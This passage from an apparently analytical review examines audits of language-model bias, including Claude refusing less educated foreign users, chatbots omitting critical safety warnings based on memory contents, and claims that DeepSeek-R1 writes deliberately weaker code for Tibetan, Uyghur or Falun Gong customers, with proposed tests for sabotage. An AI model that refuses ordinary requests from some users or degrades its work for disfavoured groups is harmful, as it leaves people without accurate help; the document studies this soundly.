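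Some biographies also improved Claude's answers. It answered 78.2 per cent of the TruthfulQA questions correctly with no biography, 82.2 per cent with that of a highly educated Chinese man, and 72.3 per cent with that of a highly educated Iranian woman. Adding any text can help or harm, but that doesn't readily explain a 10-point difference between two short academic biographies. Nationality is one other possible explanation, and typing errors are another, because the researchers left the original errors in the biographies. One Iranian user calls himself "an PhD student", while an American user's biography has no such mistake.

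The most closely matched biographies in the study differed only in the name, which made the user male or female. Claude averaged about 2 points lower on TruthfulQA for highly educated women than for highly educated men, a difference Poole-Dayan and colleagues report as significant. The biographies' length and other content can't explain this difference, but the study used only one name for each sex and country, so these particular names could.

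GPT-4 showed little sign of a targeted effect. Its scores for the matched pairs were all within 2 points of the control on both tests. It lost 2 to 3 points on SciQ with the six less educated biographies, but the loss was about as large for Americans as for Iranians. The corresponding highly educated biographies were human-written, so education and the origin of the text changed together, as they did for Llama 3.

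### Refusals to less educated foreign users

Claude's refusals are the strongest evidence of targeting. It refused 3.61 per cent of questions with no biography, and the rates for the four types of user were:

| | Highly educated | Less educated |
|---|---|---|
| American | 3.32 | 3.01 |
| Foreign | 3.77 | 10.9 |

Only the combination of being foreign and less educated had a clear effect on Claude's refusal rate. Less education raised the rate by 7.1 points for foreign users and lowered it by 0.3 points for Americans. If Claude had refused because a biography added text to the prompt, the rates for all four user types should have risen. If it had reacted to foreign users or to less educated users in general, the rates for both types in that group should have risen. GPT-4 and Llama 3 did not refuse any of the four types more often than they refused a user with no biography.

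Claude's wording supports the same conclusion. With no biography, it answered "nuclear" when asked which bombs release an especially large share of their energy as heat. With the Russian villager, it refused to discuss the question and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead. In another refusal, it explained that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". A model that had just lost track of the question would be unlikely to give that reason.

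### Dialect, caricature and role-play

Even a targeted effect may not be caused by the user's stated education or nationality. The researchers had GPT-4 write the biographies for the main experiment, asking for someone "very uneducated" and adding "and speaks poor English" for non-native speakers. The resulting biographies are caricatures, and the researchers acknowledge in the 2024 version that this may exaggerate the effects. Alexei's biography is unusually vivid, so he differs from other users in more than education. The study had no equally vivid control, such as a colourful villager with a degree.

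The biographies also put dialect and broken grammar into the prompt, which can affect a model even when no identity is stated. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) created 190,911 variants of real users' writing requests that differed in fluency, and gave them to 34 open models. The models did not copy spelling mistakes into their answers, but they did mirror the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the request. Overall answer quality differed substantially between the least and most fluent requests.

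Patel's results fit this explanation. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate with her biography than with none, although she has a doctorate in astrophysics. But her biography also adds length and personal detail, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of her grammar.

Dialect doesn't always make service worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* separated dialect from stated identity by having two open models complete sentences from Wikipedia about race, gender, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user said he was a White, Black or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, he stated no identity but wrote the instruction in African American Vernacular English or Singaporean English. Stated identities increased refusals, whereas dialect reduced them to nearly zero. The White sales executive was a placebo identity. The study had no equivalent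 control for dialect, such as an instruction in informal Standard English, even though the dialect instructions were chattier than the standard one and began with "Yo" or "Eh".

Some of Claude's replies suggest another explanation, that it took the biography as a description of its own role. Asked about investing, it wrote, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters," and in another reply it described its own "schoolin'". The prompt was a first-person biography followed by a question, with no indication in the system prompt of whose biography it was. In other replies, Claude clearly addressed the user, once by name, so role-play can't explain everything. Still, a model that imitates an uninformed person may give wrong answers because it treats them as part of the task.

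A replication could separate these explanations by crossing education with language. Jimmy's life story and the neuroscientist's would each appear once in Jimmy's dialect and once in Standard English. A line such as "The following describes the user" would make role-play less likely. Adding several equally long and vivid biographies of educated users would help distinguish a reaction to low education from a reaction to a memorable character.

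### Eighteen identities without a designed placebo

More recent work covers newer models but doesn't always have better controls. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, tested Llama 3.3-70B, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B with 18 user identities, including "Muslim", "unemployed" and "senior citizen". They measured factual accuracy, general knowledge, the handling of ambiguous questions, and refusals of unsafe requests. Their measure of disparity was

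PB = (1/18) Σ |s_i − s̄|

where s_i is the model's score for identity i and s̄ is the average over all 18. If half the identities scored 79 and the other half 81, PB would be 1 point.

Random variation alone makes PB positive, as it does the total variation distance. Llama's PB was 0.34 on 2,500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Chance alone would produce a value that large if about one answer in ten changed between right and wrong when the same prompt was rerun, which is plausible for a test on which the model gets half the answers right. Llama's PB was 0.89 on 790 TruthfulQA questions. Chance alone would produce that value if about one answer in five changed, which seems too many for a choice between two options. Zhang and colleagues report no baseline from rerunning the same prompt, which would show whether chance explains these values.

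The largest disparity, 4.48 for gpt-oss on MMLU-Pro, is too large to be chance, but the limit on response length may have contributed to it. According to the preprint, the researchers limited every response to 512 tokens. Gpt-oss reasons before it answers, so any identity that prompted longer reasoning could have left more questions unanswered. Repeating the test with a higher limit would show whether the disparity remains.

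The study has a no-cue baseline but no designed placebo. The closest substitutes are three statements that the researchers took from real conversations to test their remedy on natural wording. On TruthfulQA, "I was born in 1985" changed Llama's accuracy by 2.07 points from the no-cue baseline, or about 16 questions. "As a father" changed it by 0.93 points and "I am interning at a company" by 0.81. The largest gap between any two of the 18 identities was 3.8 per cent. A birth year, which should be irrelevant to nearly all the questions, therefore had an effect of the same order as the demographic identities. The published figures are absolute differences, so they don't show whether accuracy rose or fell.

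Zhang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to read from Llama's internal activity whether an answer was true. The classifier was 86 to 87 per cent accurate for every identity, while the accuracy of the written answers varied more. They conclude that identity affects how the model produces an answer but not its knowledge. This doesn't show whether the cause is discrimination or distraction, since an irrelevant sentence can also worsen a model's answer to a question it has the knowledge to answer.

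Their remedy works in either case. It finds identity terms in the user's message, uses a language model to judge whether each matters to the question, and removes those that don't. The model then answers the shortened message. An optional last step adapts the answer's style to the user and checks that the content hasn't changed. The method reduced disparities by 66.3 per cent on average, and Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA was 80.5 per cent, about the same as with no identity (80.3). Removing the identity makes the 18 prompts nearly identical, so a large reduction was to be expected whatever caused the disparities.

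### Personas and irrelevant lines in a chatbot's memory

*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) used better controls and newer models. It tested five models on 100 everyday questions and changed only what the chatbot's memory contained. Each question had an answer key of critical information. For instance, a user with an attached garage who asks where to put a generator needs a warning about carbon monoxide. The missing rate is the share of answers that left out at least one critical item, as judged by two other models.

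One experiment added a single line that said the user spoke English as a second language, had left school at 15, had a low income or had dyslexia. Cahyono predicted that at least one of these personas would raise the missing rate by 10 percentage points or more for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro. None did, and the largest increase was 8 points, for Gemini with the second-language persona.

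Cahyono concludes that identity alone barely causes models to withhold information. The result is evidence against large effects of a one-line persona, but the 95 per cent interval for the 8-point increase is 1 to 15, which includes the predicted 10. The control was also the ordinary memory rather than a memory with a placebo line added. Three irrelevant lines raised Gemini's missing rate by 12 points, so most or all of the 8 points could come from adding a line, whatever its content.

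Another experiment did include that kind of control. It compared a memory that described the user as anxious about detailed health or money information and "not good with numbers" with a memory of about the same length that contained three irrelevant lines. The table shows missing rates in per cent, and its last column can differ by a point from the others because of rounding:

| Model | Ordinary memory | With irrelevant lines | With anxious traits | Traits compared with irrelevant lines |
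|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16 | 28 | 38 | +10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 6 | 18 | +12 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9 | 14 | 19 | +6 (not significant) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 7 | 10 | +3 (not significant) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 12 | +7 |

In Gemini, a comparison with the ordinary memory would have made the traits appear to cause a 22-point increase, but irrelevant lines caused more than half of it. In DeepSeek, the irrelevant lines did no harm, so the stricter control barely changed the result. Unlike most of the effects in the reanalyses of MedPerturb and DiscrimEval, at least part of this effect remained under the stricter control in three of the five models.

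DeepSeek's reasoning supports the view that it was reacting to the user. With the anxious traits in memory, 78 per cent of its reasoning traces included a decision to leave something out because of the user, compared with 1 per cent for the ordinary memory. The traits are still an imperfect test of discrimination, because a note that detailed information overwhelms someone is close to a request for less of it, and the user may want some simplification. The harm comes from leaving out the carbon monoxide warning along with the inessential details.

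Long memories had a larger effect. Gemini's missing rate was 16 per cent with the short memory and 40 per cent with a long memory of eighteen ordinary dated entries. When one of those entries was a preference for short, simple answers, the rate was 63 per cent. The preference seems to add 47 points if the control is the short memory, but the increase is 23 points if the control is the same long memory without the preference.

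### Harm without targeting

A user who misses a safety warning is just as badly informed whether the chatbot left it out because its memory was full of irrelevant notes or because it reacted to the user's education. General effects, which don't depend on who the user is, can also reach many users. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) gave models the profiles or chat histories of ten simulated users and then asked 514 general-knowledge questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower with each of the ten users than in any run without user information. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite this work as evidence of a general loss of performance both in simulations and among real users. The evidence from real users is narrower. Eight hundred people pasted questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts, but only four questions came from benchmarks, and the researchers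 had chosen ones on which the models' answers already varied. Answers to the two general-knowledge questions varied more in real accounts, but that isn't enough to estimate an average loss.

The diagnosis matters most for choosing a remedy. If any long biography lowers accuracy, as it may have done for Llama 3, the developer can shorten the stored profile or omit it when a question doesn't need it. If the model withholds information from less educated foreigners, omitting the profile helps only if those users don't reveal the same facts in their question or through the way they write. The developer would also need to change how the model responds to such users, then retest it with matched biographies.

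Some remedies help even when the cause is unknown. Cahyono had models list the points a user must know before showing them the user's traits and preferences, then had them write a simplified answer that included those points. In a test that combined anxious traits, a preference for short answers and a request to keep things simple, this lowered the missing rate from 68 to 44 per cent for Gemini and from 47 to 19 per cent for DeepSeek, though neither model returned to the rate for ordinary memory. Instructing the models not to omit important information was less effective and mostly led them to admit that they had left something out.

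A general effect can also create a disparity between groups if one group encounters its cause more often. Suppose that half of the users in group A have long memories, compared with a tenth of those in group B, and that the chatbot reacts to long memories as Gemini did, whoever the user is. The average missing rates are then

A: 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 16 = 28 per cent

B: 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 16 = 18.4 per cent

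The 9.6-point gap is the difference in exposure (40 percentage points) multiplied by the effect of a long memory (24 points). The shares are invented, but similar differences are plausible. For example, people with chronic illnesses may tell a chatbot more about themselves because their questions require it, and the chatbot may then use those notes in unrelated conversations.

In this example, an audit that gave both groups memories of equal length would find no difference. It would correctly show that the model's responses don't depend on group membership, but it would miss the gap that users experience. Fluency raises the same problem as rare names, because a control with equally poor grammar would hide a real disadvantage for non-native speakers.

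Detecting such disparities requires data on what users' prompts and memories contain. An auditor could have people from different groups ask the same questions from their own accounts, as Wang, Ho and Koyejo's participants did, and compare the quality of each group's answers. The auditor could then repeat the questions with the memories switched off. If the gap disappeared, the memories would be the likely cause, and matched controls could help show whether their length or their content produced it.

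## Claims that a model sabotages work for disfavoured groups

Some audits have led to accusations that a model deliberately does bad work for certain groups. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the US security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. These included Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned.

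CrowdStrike did not accuse DeepSeek of sabotage, but others drew that kind of conclusion from its study. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) quotes US congressman Darin LaHood, who took the study as evidence that the CCP would use "any tool at its disposal" against the United States. A machine-written entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups*, classified the result as harm that had already occurred, although nobody had used the code.

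Policy on Chinese models has since become stricter. According to SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026), the US Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. In November 2026, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the CCP warned that Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Whether R1 treats China's critics differently therefore has practical consequences, and the answer depends on the audit's controls.

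### What CrowdStrike tested

CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in 10 categories, such as cryptography and database access. The system prompt told the model it was a code-generating assistant, and most versions added an identity cue, a phrase describing the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". CrowdStrike ran every task five times with each of 121 versions of the system prompt, which gave 250 answers per version and 30,250 per model. The researchers ran R1 from its published weights, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

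Another language model acted as judge, scoring each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person also scored 85 of the answers, and the judge was 91 per cent accurate at identifying vulnerable code. That accuracy is reasonable overall, but 85 answers are too few to tell whether the judge made different errors for different customers. CrowdStrike does not say whether the judge could see who the customer was.

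R1's code was vulnerable 19 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned no customer, and 27.2 per cent of the time when the code was for "an industrial control system based in Tibet". Industrial control systems run equipment such as pumps and power stations.

The study included closer comparisons than this one. CrowdStrike lists 12 options for the type of customer and 9 for the geopolitical phrase, including "none" in each. Combining them gives 108 versions, and 13 named organisations bring the total to exactly 121. CrowdStrike therefore almost certainly tested an industrial control system with no location and one "based in the USA". The American version has the same form as the Tibetan one and would be a much better control than a blank, but CrowdStrike published no rate for it.

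The only published hint about American customers is in press coverage from two months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, which summarises a Washington Post report on CrowdStrike's tests, reports that American clients received the most secure code, but again gives no rate. If that is correct, extra text alone could not explain the result for Tibet. The United States is not a neutral location either, because a model's training data probably covers American security standards far more than any other country's. Phrases such as "based in Portugal" and "based in Uruguay" would make better placebos.

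### Why irrelevant words can change the code

CrowdStrike reasoned that the added phrases were irrelevant to the coding tasks, so if the model had no bias, "they should not have had any effect" on the code. The absence of an effect was its null hypothesis, the assumption that a statistical test tries to reject.

An unbiased model could easily fail that test. In other experiments, adding house numbers, favourite colours and sentences about computers to prompts has changed models' answers. Rejecting CrowdStrike's null hypothesis would therefore show only that R1 is sensitive to its prompt. A suitable null hypothesis for a claim about Tibet is that "based in Tibet" changes the security of the code no more than equally striking phrases unrelated to Chinese politics.

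Some of CrowdStrike's phrases are also relevant to the task. "In a highly sensitive environment" suggests that the code needs extra care, and software for industrial equipment often has to work with old devices that lack modern security features. A competent programmer might write different code for such customers without being prejudiced against them.

### The September figures

The press coverage from September 2025 supplies part of the missing baseline. According to Tom's Hardware, 22.8 per cent of R1's code for an industrial control system contained flaws when the prompt named no group. If CrowdStrike scored the code in the same way for both reports, the increase for Tibet splits into two parts:

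27.2 − 19 = (22.8 − 19) + (27.2 − 22.8) = 3.8 + 4.4

Nearly half of the 8.2-point increase would then come from the industrial control system and only 4.4 points from Tibet.

The flaw rate was 42.1 per cent when the industrial control system was for the Islamic State, higher than for Tibet or Taiwan and the highest in either report. This doesn't fit well with the idea that R1 writes bad code specifically for China's critics. China bans the Islamic State, but so do many governments that have no quarrel with Falun Gong or Tibet. A general reaction to alarming customers would explain this ranking better, although R1 could also be sensitive to Chinese politics.

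Refusals make the figure for the Islamic State harder to interpret. R1 refused 61 per cent of requests for the Islamic State and 45 per cent of those for Falun Gong. CrowdStrike seems to have left refusals out of the flaw rates. Rates of 22.8 and 27.2 per cent would be 57 and 68 of 250 answers, but no whole number of answers out of 250 gives 42.1 per cent.

Suppose that the 61 per cent also applies to the industrial control system and that R1 refused nothing when the prompt named no group. The results for each 100 requests would be:

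| | No group named | Islamic State |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0 | 61 |
| Programs with flaws | 22.8 | 16.4 |
| Programs without flaws | 77.2 | 22.6 |
| Flawed share of the programs written | 22.8 per cent | 42.1 per cent |

The Islamic State would get fewer flawed programs than a customer with no named group, but a larger share of its programs would have flaws. The refusals could account for the whole gap if R1 refused mainly the tasks that it usually handles securely. Only about 10 per cent of the refused tasks would have to have produced flawed code if completed, compared with 42 per cent of the tasks that R1 did complete. Such a large difference seems unlikely, but CrowdStrike could check by comparing only the tasks that R1 completed for both customers.

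The refusals are better evidence of sensitivity to Chinese politics than the flaw rates are. CrowdStrike found that Western models almost always wrote code for Falun Gong. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* adds that Western models refuse requests linked to terrorism, so they are not simply more willing to help everyone. R1's written reasoning also suggests political sensitivity. In one case, it described Falun Gong as "a sensitive group" and discussed whether helping might break R1's policies. The reasoning often included a detailed plan for the program, but R1 then refused in one sentence.

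### How strong the evidence for Tibet is

CrowdStrike did not publish a significance test for the Tibetan control system, but the published rates allow a rough calculation. For two rates p₁ and p₂ from n answers each, with average p, the difference in standard errors is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[2p(1 − p)/n]

With n = 250, the results are:

| Comparison | Difference | z | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
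| Tibetan control system and no customer | 8.2 points | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Tibetan control system and control system with no group | 4.4 points | 1.1 | 0.26 |
| Control system with no group and no customer | 3.8 points | 1.0 | 0.30 |

On its own, the comparison with the blank prompt would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison with the better control would not.

CrowdStrike also had 120 versions to compare with the blank prompt. A Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to about 0.0004, and a version would need a flaw rate of about 33 per cent to meet it. Even if all 120 versions had a true rate of 19 per cent, the highest measured rate would average about 25 per cent by chance. The Tibetan example may well be among the highest, because CrowdStrike describes the increase for politically sensitive subjects as "up to 50%". Uren suspected cherry-picking for this reason,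 noting that CrowdStrike gave no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other customers in Tibet.

These calculations assume that the 250 answers are independent, that both versions have the same number of scored answers, and that the September and November reports used comparable scoring. Independence is doubtful because each task appears five times. Using the same 50 tasks for both versions reduces the noise, which would make z too low. But if the effect of mentioning Tibet varies between tasks, z would be too high as evidence about coding in general. Results for each task would resolve this.

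The calculation also doesn't settle CrowdStrike's broader claim that mentions of Falun Gong, the Uyghurs or Tibet led to "significantly less secure code". CrowdStrike may have pooled several types of customer to reach that conclusion. Pooling all 12 types would give 3,000 answers for each geopolitical phrase, enough for a difference of 2 or 3 percentage points to be significant on the same assumptions. Without the pooled rates, readers can't tell whether the broader claim has better support than the example.

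In CrowdStrike's most striking demonstration, researchers asked R1 for a complete web app for Uyghurs, in a prompt that combined several sensitive phrases. R1 produced a working site with an administrators' page but no login checks, so anyone could open that page and read users' data. Every repetition produced an app with severe flaws, and 35 per cent of the apps stored passwords with weak protection or none. When the researchers used a placebo identity, asking for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much less severe.

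The fan club result makes it less likely that naming just any customer would have had the same effect. But CrowdStrike doesn't report the number of runs or the flaw rate for the fan club prompt, and the two prompts differed in how politically charged they were as well as in ethnicity. A site for activists from a minority outside China would have been a closer match.

### A failed replication

Kroiz and Singh, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, tried to reproduce the result in four ways:

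- They gave R1 20 tasks, five times each, with two of CrowdStrike's sensitive phrases and a control phrase. A model scored the code from 1 to 5.
- They replaced the scale with a yes-or-no question for each task, such as whether the code was open to SQL injection, an attack that smuggles commands into a database query.
- They tested whether the phrases made R1 worse at programming in general.
- They ran 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a test set that Meta and CrowdStrike created. It detects flaws with fixed rules instead of a model's judgement.

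None of the security tests showed a noticeable difference between the sensitive phrases and the control phrase, and R1 solved the general programming problems normally. The control phrase makes this design better than a comparison with a blank prompt. Scoring by fixed rules also removes the possibility that a judge reacts to the customer.

The replication is still weak evidence that the effect doesn't exist. With 100 answers per condition, a test would detect a rise from 19 to 27.2 per cent only about 3 times in 10. In one test, 85 per cent of R1's code counted as vulnerable even without a sensitive phrase. If adding a phrase increased the odds of a flaw by as much as in CrowdStrike's example, that rate would rise only to 90 per cent. A commenter who read some of the answers agreed that the code was insecure, so the high rate was not necessarily due to errors by the judge. The tasks may have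 invited insecure solutions.

The CyberSecEval test was larger, with 282 samples per condition. If R1's rate without a sensitive phrase was 19 per cent there too, a test of that size would detect CrowdStrike's effect about 6 times in 10. Kroiz and Singh warn that they have no background in security and that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design.

They also had trouble provoking refusals. In one set of programming problems, R1 worked normally for a company that promoted Falun Gong's ideology. It began to refuse only when they added that the company was affiliated with "a Falun Gong terrorist group". CrowdStrike's 45 per cent refusal rate may therefore depend on the wording of its prompts. The word "terrorist" would make many models refuse, regardless of the group named.

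### Later tests with better controls

In *What's in America's Code?*, the US government contractor Booz Allen (2026) compared four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6, using 27 versions of the system prompt. CrowdStrike's published comparison lacked several of these. Four named an ordinary customer: a football fan club, a personal blog, a hobby photographer and a restaurant. Others named a Chinese government agency and an organisation affiliated with the Islamic State.

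The published results for code security make little use of these controls. They compare a US federal agency with no customer. The vulnerability score rose by 130 per cent for Qwen3-Coder, 20 per cent for MiniMax M2.5 and 5 per cent for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It did not change for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18 per cent for Claude. Qwen3-Coder's increase is too large to dismiss as a small fluctuation, but it could be a reaction to government work or to any named customer. The scores for the restaurant and the Chinese agency would help distinguish these possibilities.

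Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities because of refusals. An even spread over five models and 27 versions would give seven or eight scored runs per combination, but the researchers repeated key tests up to 15 times.

Booz Allen's results fit poorly with the press report that R1 wrote its most secure code for American clients, although Booz Allen describes them as consistent with other studies. The two studies tested different models, and a federal agency is not a typical American client. Even so, we would not expect both results if Chinese models simply sabotaged American customers.

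Booz Allen's best control was for refusals. Its researchers wrote pairs of requests from US agencies that named different adversaries, such as a tool for detecting either Chinese or Russian state hackers. A model that avoids military or intelligence work should refuse both. Booz Allen reports that the Chinese models refused the Chinese version and accepted the Russian one in every case. Its chart contradicts this, because the refusal rates for China-related tasks range from 2 to 80 per cent across the five models. The design is sound, but readers need the refusal rates for each version.

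*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) used a more closely matched control to test code security. Luria works for Hirundo, a company that sells a remedy for the problem. Hirundo had a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder build the same web service for storing private secrets 190 times for each of several customers. Hirundo then attacked each running app with ready-made exploits instead of relying on a judge. Apps for "a US defense contractor" were 19 per cent more likely to be hackable than apps for "a Chinese defense contractor".

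The descriptions of those two customers differ in one word and are equally military, so distraction and a general aversion to weapons are unlikely explanations. Chance is harder to exclude, because 19 per cent is a relative increase and its statistical significance depends on the baseline rate. If 40 per cent of the Chinese contractor's apps were hackable, the American figure would be 47.6 per cent and z would be 1.5. If the Chinese figure were 60 per cent, z would be 2.3.

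Luria also highlights that apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 per cent more likely to leak secrets. When the instructions asked for secure code, the US contractor's apps were 27 per cent more likely to be hackable than those of neutral customers. Each of the three findings uses a different comparison or measure. Unless Hirundo chose these comparisons and measures in advance, the reported gaps may be the largest of many it could have reported.

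### Four explanations and how to separate them

A real difference in code quality could have at least four causes, each of which calls for its own control:

| Explanation | What would cause the flaws | Control that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Any added customer | Ordinary customers, such as a restaurant or a company "based in Portugal" |
| General wariness | Any customer that seems dangerous or forbidden | Equally controversial customers with no link to China |
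| Learned association | Links that the model has learned between the group and bad code or bad conduct | Other places with little software in the training text, and related models with different political training |
| Deliberate sabotage | An aim of harming the group | The same customer with code that could or could not harm it |

If distraction explains the flaws, their rates should be similar whether the prompt mentions Tibet, Portugal or a restaurant. The football fan club and the report about American clients suggest that distraction isn't the whole explanation, but neither has a published flaw rate. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, R1's payment code for a bank in Tibet contained passwords in plain view, but it also wasn't valid PHP, the language the task required. This suggests a general loss of quality, because a hidden weakness can do little harm in code that doesn't run.

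General wariness would explain why the Islamic State had a higher flaw rate than Tibet. A case from Booz Allen shows how wariness might lead to flawed code. A user with no stated identity asked MiniMax M2.5 for air-defence software. The model's reasoning included a statement that its rules forbade military work, but it wrote the code anyway. The code was buggier than usual and referred to six software packages that did not exist. The case did not involve China, but a single case can't establish that the model's reluctance caused the bugs.

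Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, developed a control that separates general caution from sensitivity to China. They asked ten models for help with lawful political activity set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. They changed only the city names and the word for the government, for example replacing Beijing with Washington or the invented town of Kingsport. General caution about protests would have led a model to refuse in all three settings. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China, while refusal rates for the foreign and fictional settings were statistically equivalent.

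The study measured refusals, but the same method would work for code. An auditor could request a membership database for a banned religious movement, once in Beijing and once in Kingsport, and compare the flaws in the code. The auditor could also vary how provocative the request is. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that Chinese models refused even a plain factual question about Tiananmen Square, whereas Phi-4, a Microsoft model, refused more as the questions became more provocative. Similarly, if a bare mention of Tibet produced flaws as severe as those from a provocative request, that would suggest the model was reacting to the topic rather than to apparent danger.

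A learned association could be political, but it could also arise because the training text contains less good code from Tibet than from the United States, as The Decoder suggests. Bhutan would be a useful control for this second explanation because it is also a small Himalayan society with little software, but is not one of the CCP's sensitive subjects. A scarcity of good code is a less plausible explanation for Taiwan, which has a large technology industry.

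CrowdStrike favours a political explanation. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, which could then have affected its code. CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in unrelated ones. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 to write insecure code, but says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause.

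An auditor could test this explanation by comparing related models. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, a model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts for which R1 had censored its answers. V3 censored its answers to about 13 per cent of them. The true gap between the models is probably smaller, because the researchers chose prompts that R1 censored. If V3's code worsened as much as R1's when the customer was Tibetan, R1's additional censorship would be an unlikely cause.

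Hirundo took a more direct approach and retrained Qwen3-Coder to remove its alignment with the CCP. Luria reports that all three gaps disappeared and treats this as proof that the alignment caused them. The result is suggestive, but it has two other possible explanations. Gaps that stand out partly by chance tend to shrink in any new test, so the original model would also need to be retested. Retraining can also change how a model reacts to prompts in general, so Hirundo would need to compare its model with one retrained to forget an unrelated subject.

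Deliberate sabotage requires more than a political association, because the model would have to introduce flaws to harm the customer. Booz Allen says the models did not insert backdoors and that it has no proof the flaws it found were intentional. Luria nonetheless describes the Booz Allen and CrowdStrike studies as early evidence of backdoors. R1 often refused openly, which doesn't look like an attempt at concealment, and none of the reasoning that CrowdStrike quotes contains a plan to weaken the code.

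An auditor could test for sabotage by varying the opportunity to do harm. The auditor would ask R1 to write the same login system for a Falun Gong group twice, once for a public website and once for a classroom exercise that nobody will put online. Sabotage would be expected to produce more flaws in the public version, while distraction and learned association have no obvious reason to. General wariness might also increase when the code is for real use, so the auditor would repeat both versions for an equally controversial group with no link to China and compare the gap between versions across the two groups.

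Auditors could also test for sabotage with a code review. Booz Allen asked models to find ten planted flaws in a program of about 700 lines, so the score is easy to check. If a model found eight flaws for a restaurant and eight for a banned sect in a fictional country, but regularly reported only the two least dangerous ones for Falun Gong, distraction and general wariness would be poor explanations. The auditor would have good reason to look for evidence of intent in the model's reasoning and internal activity.
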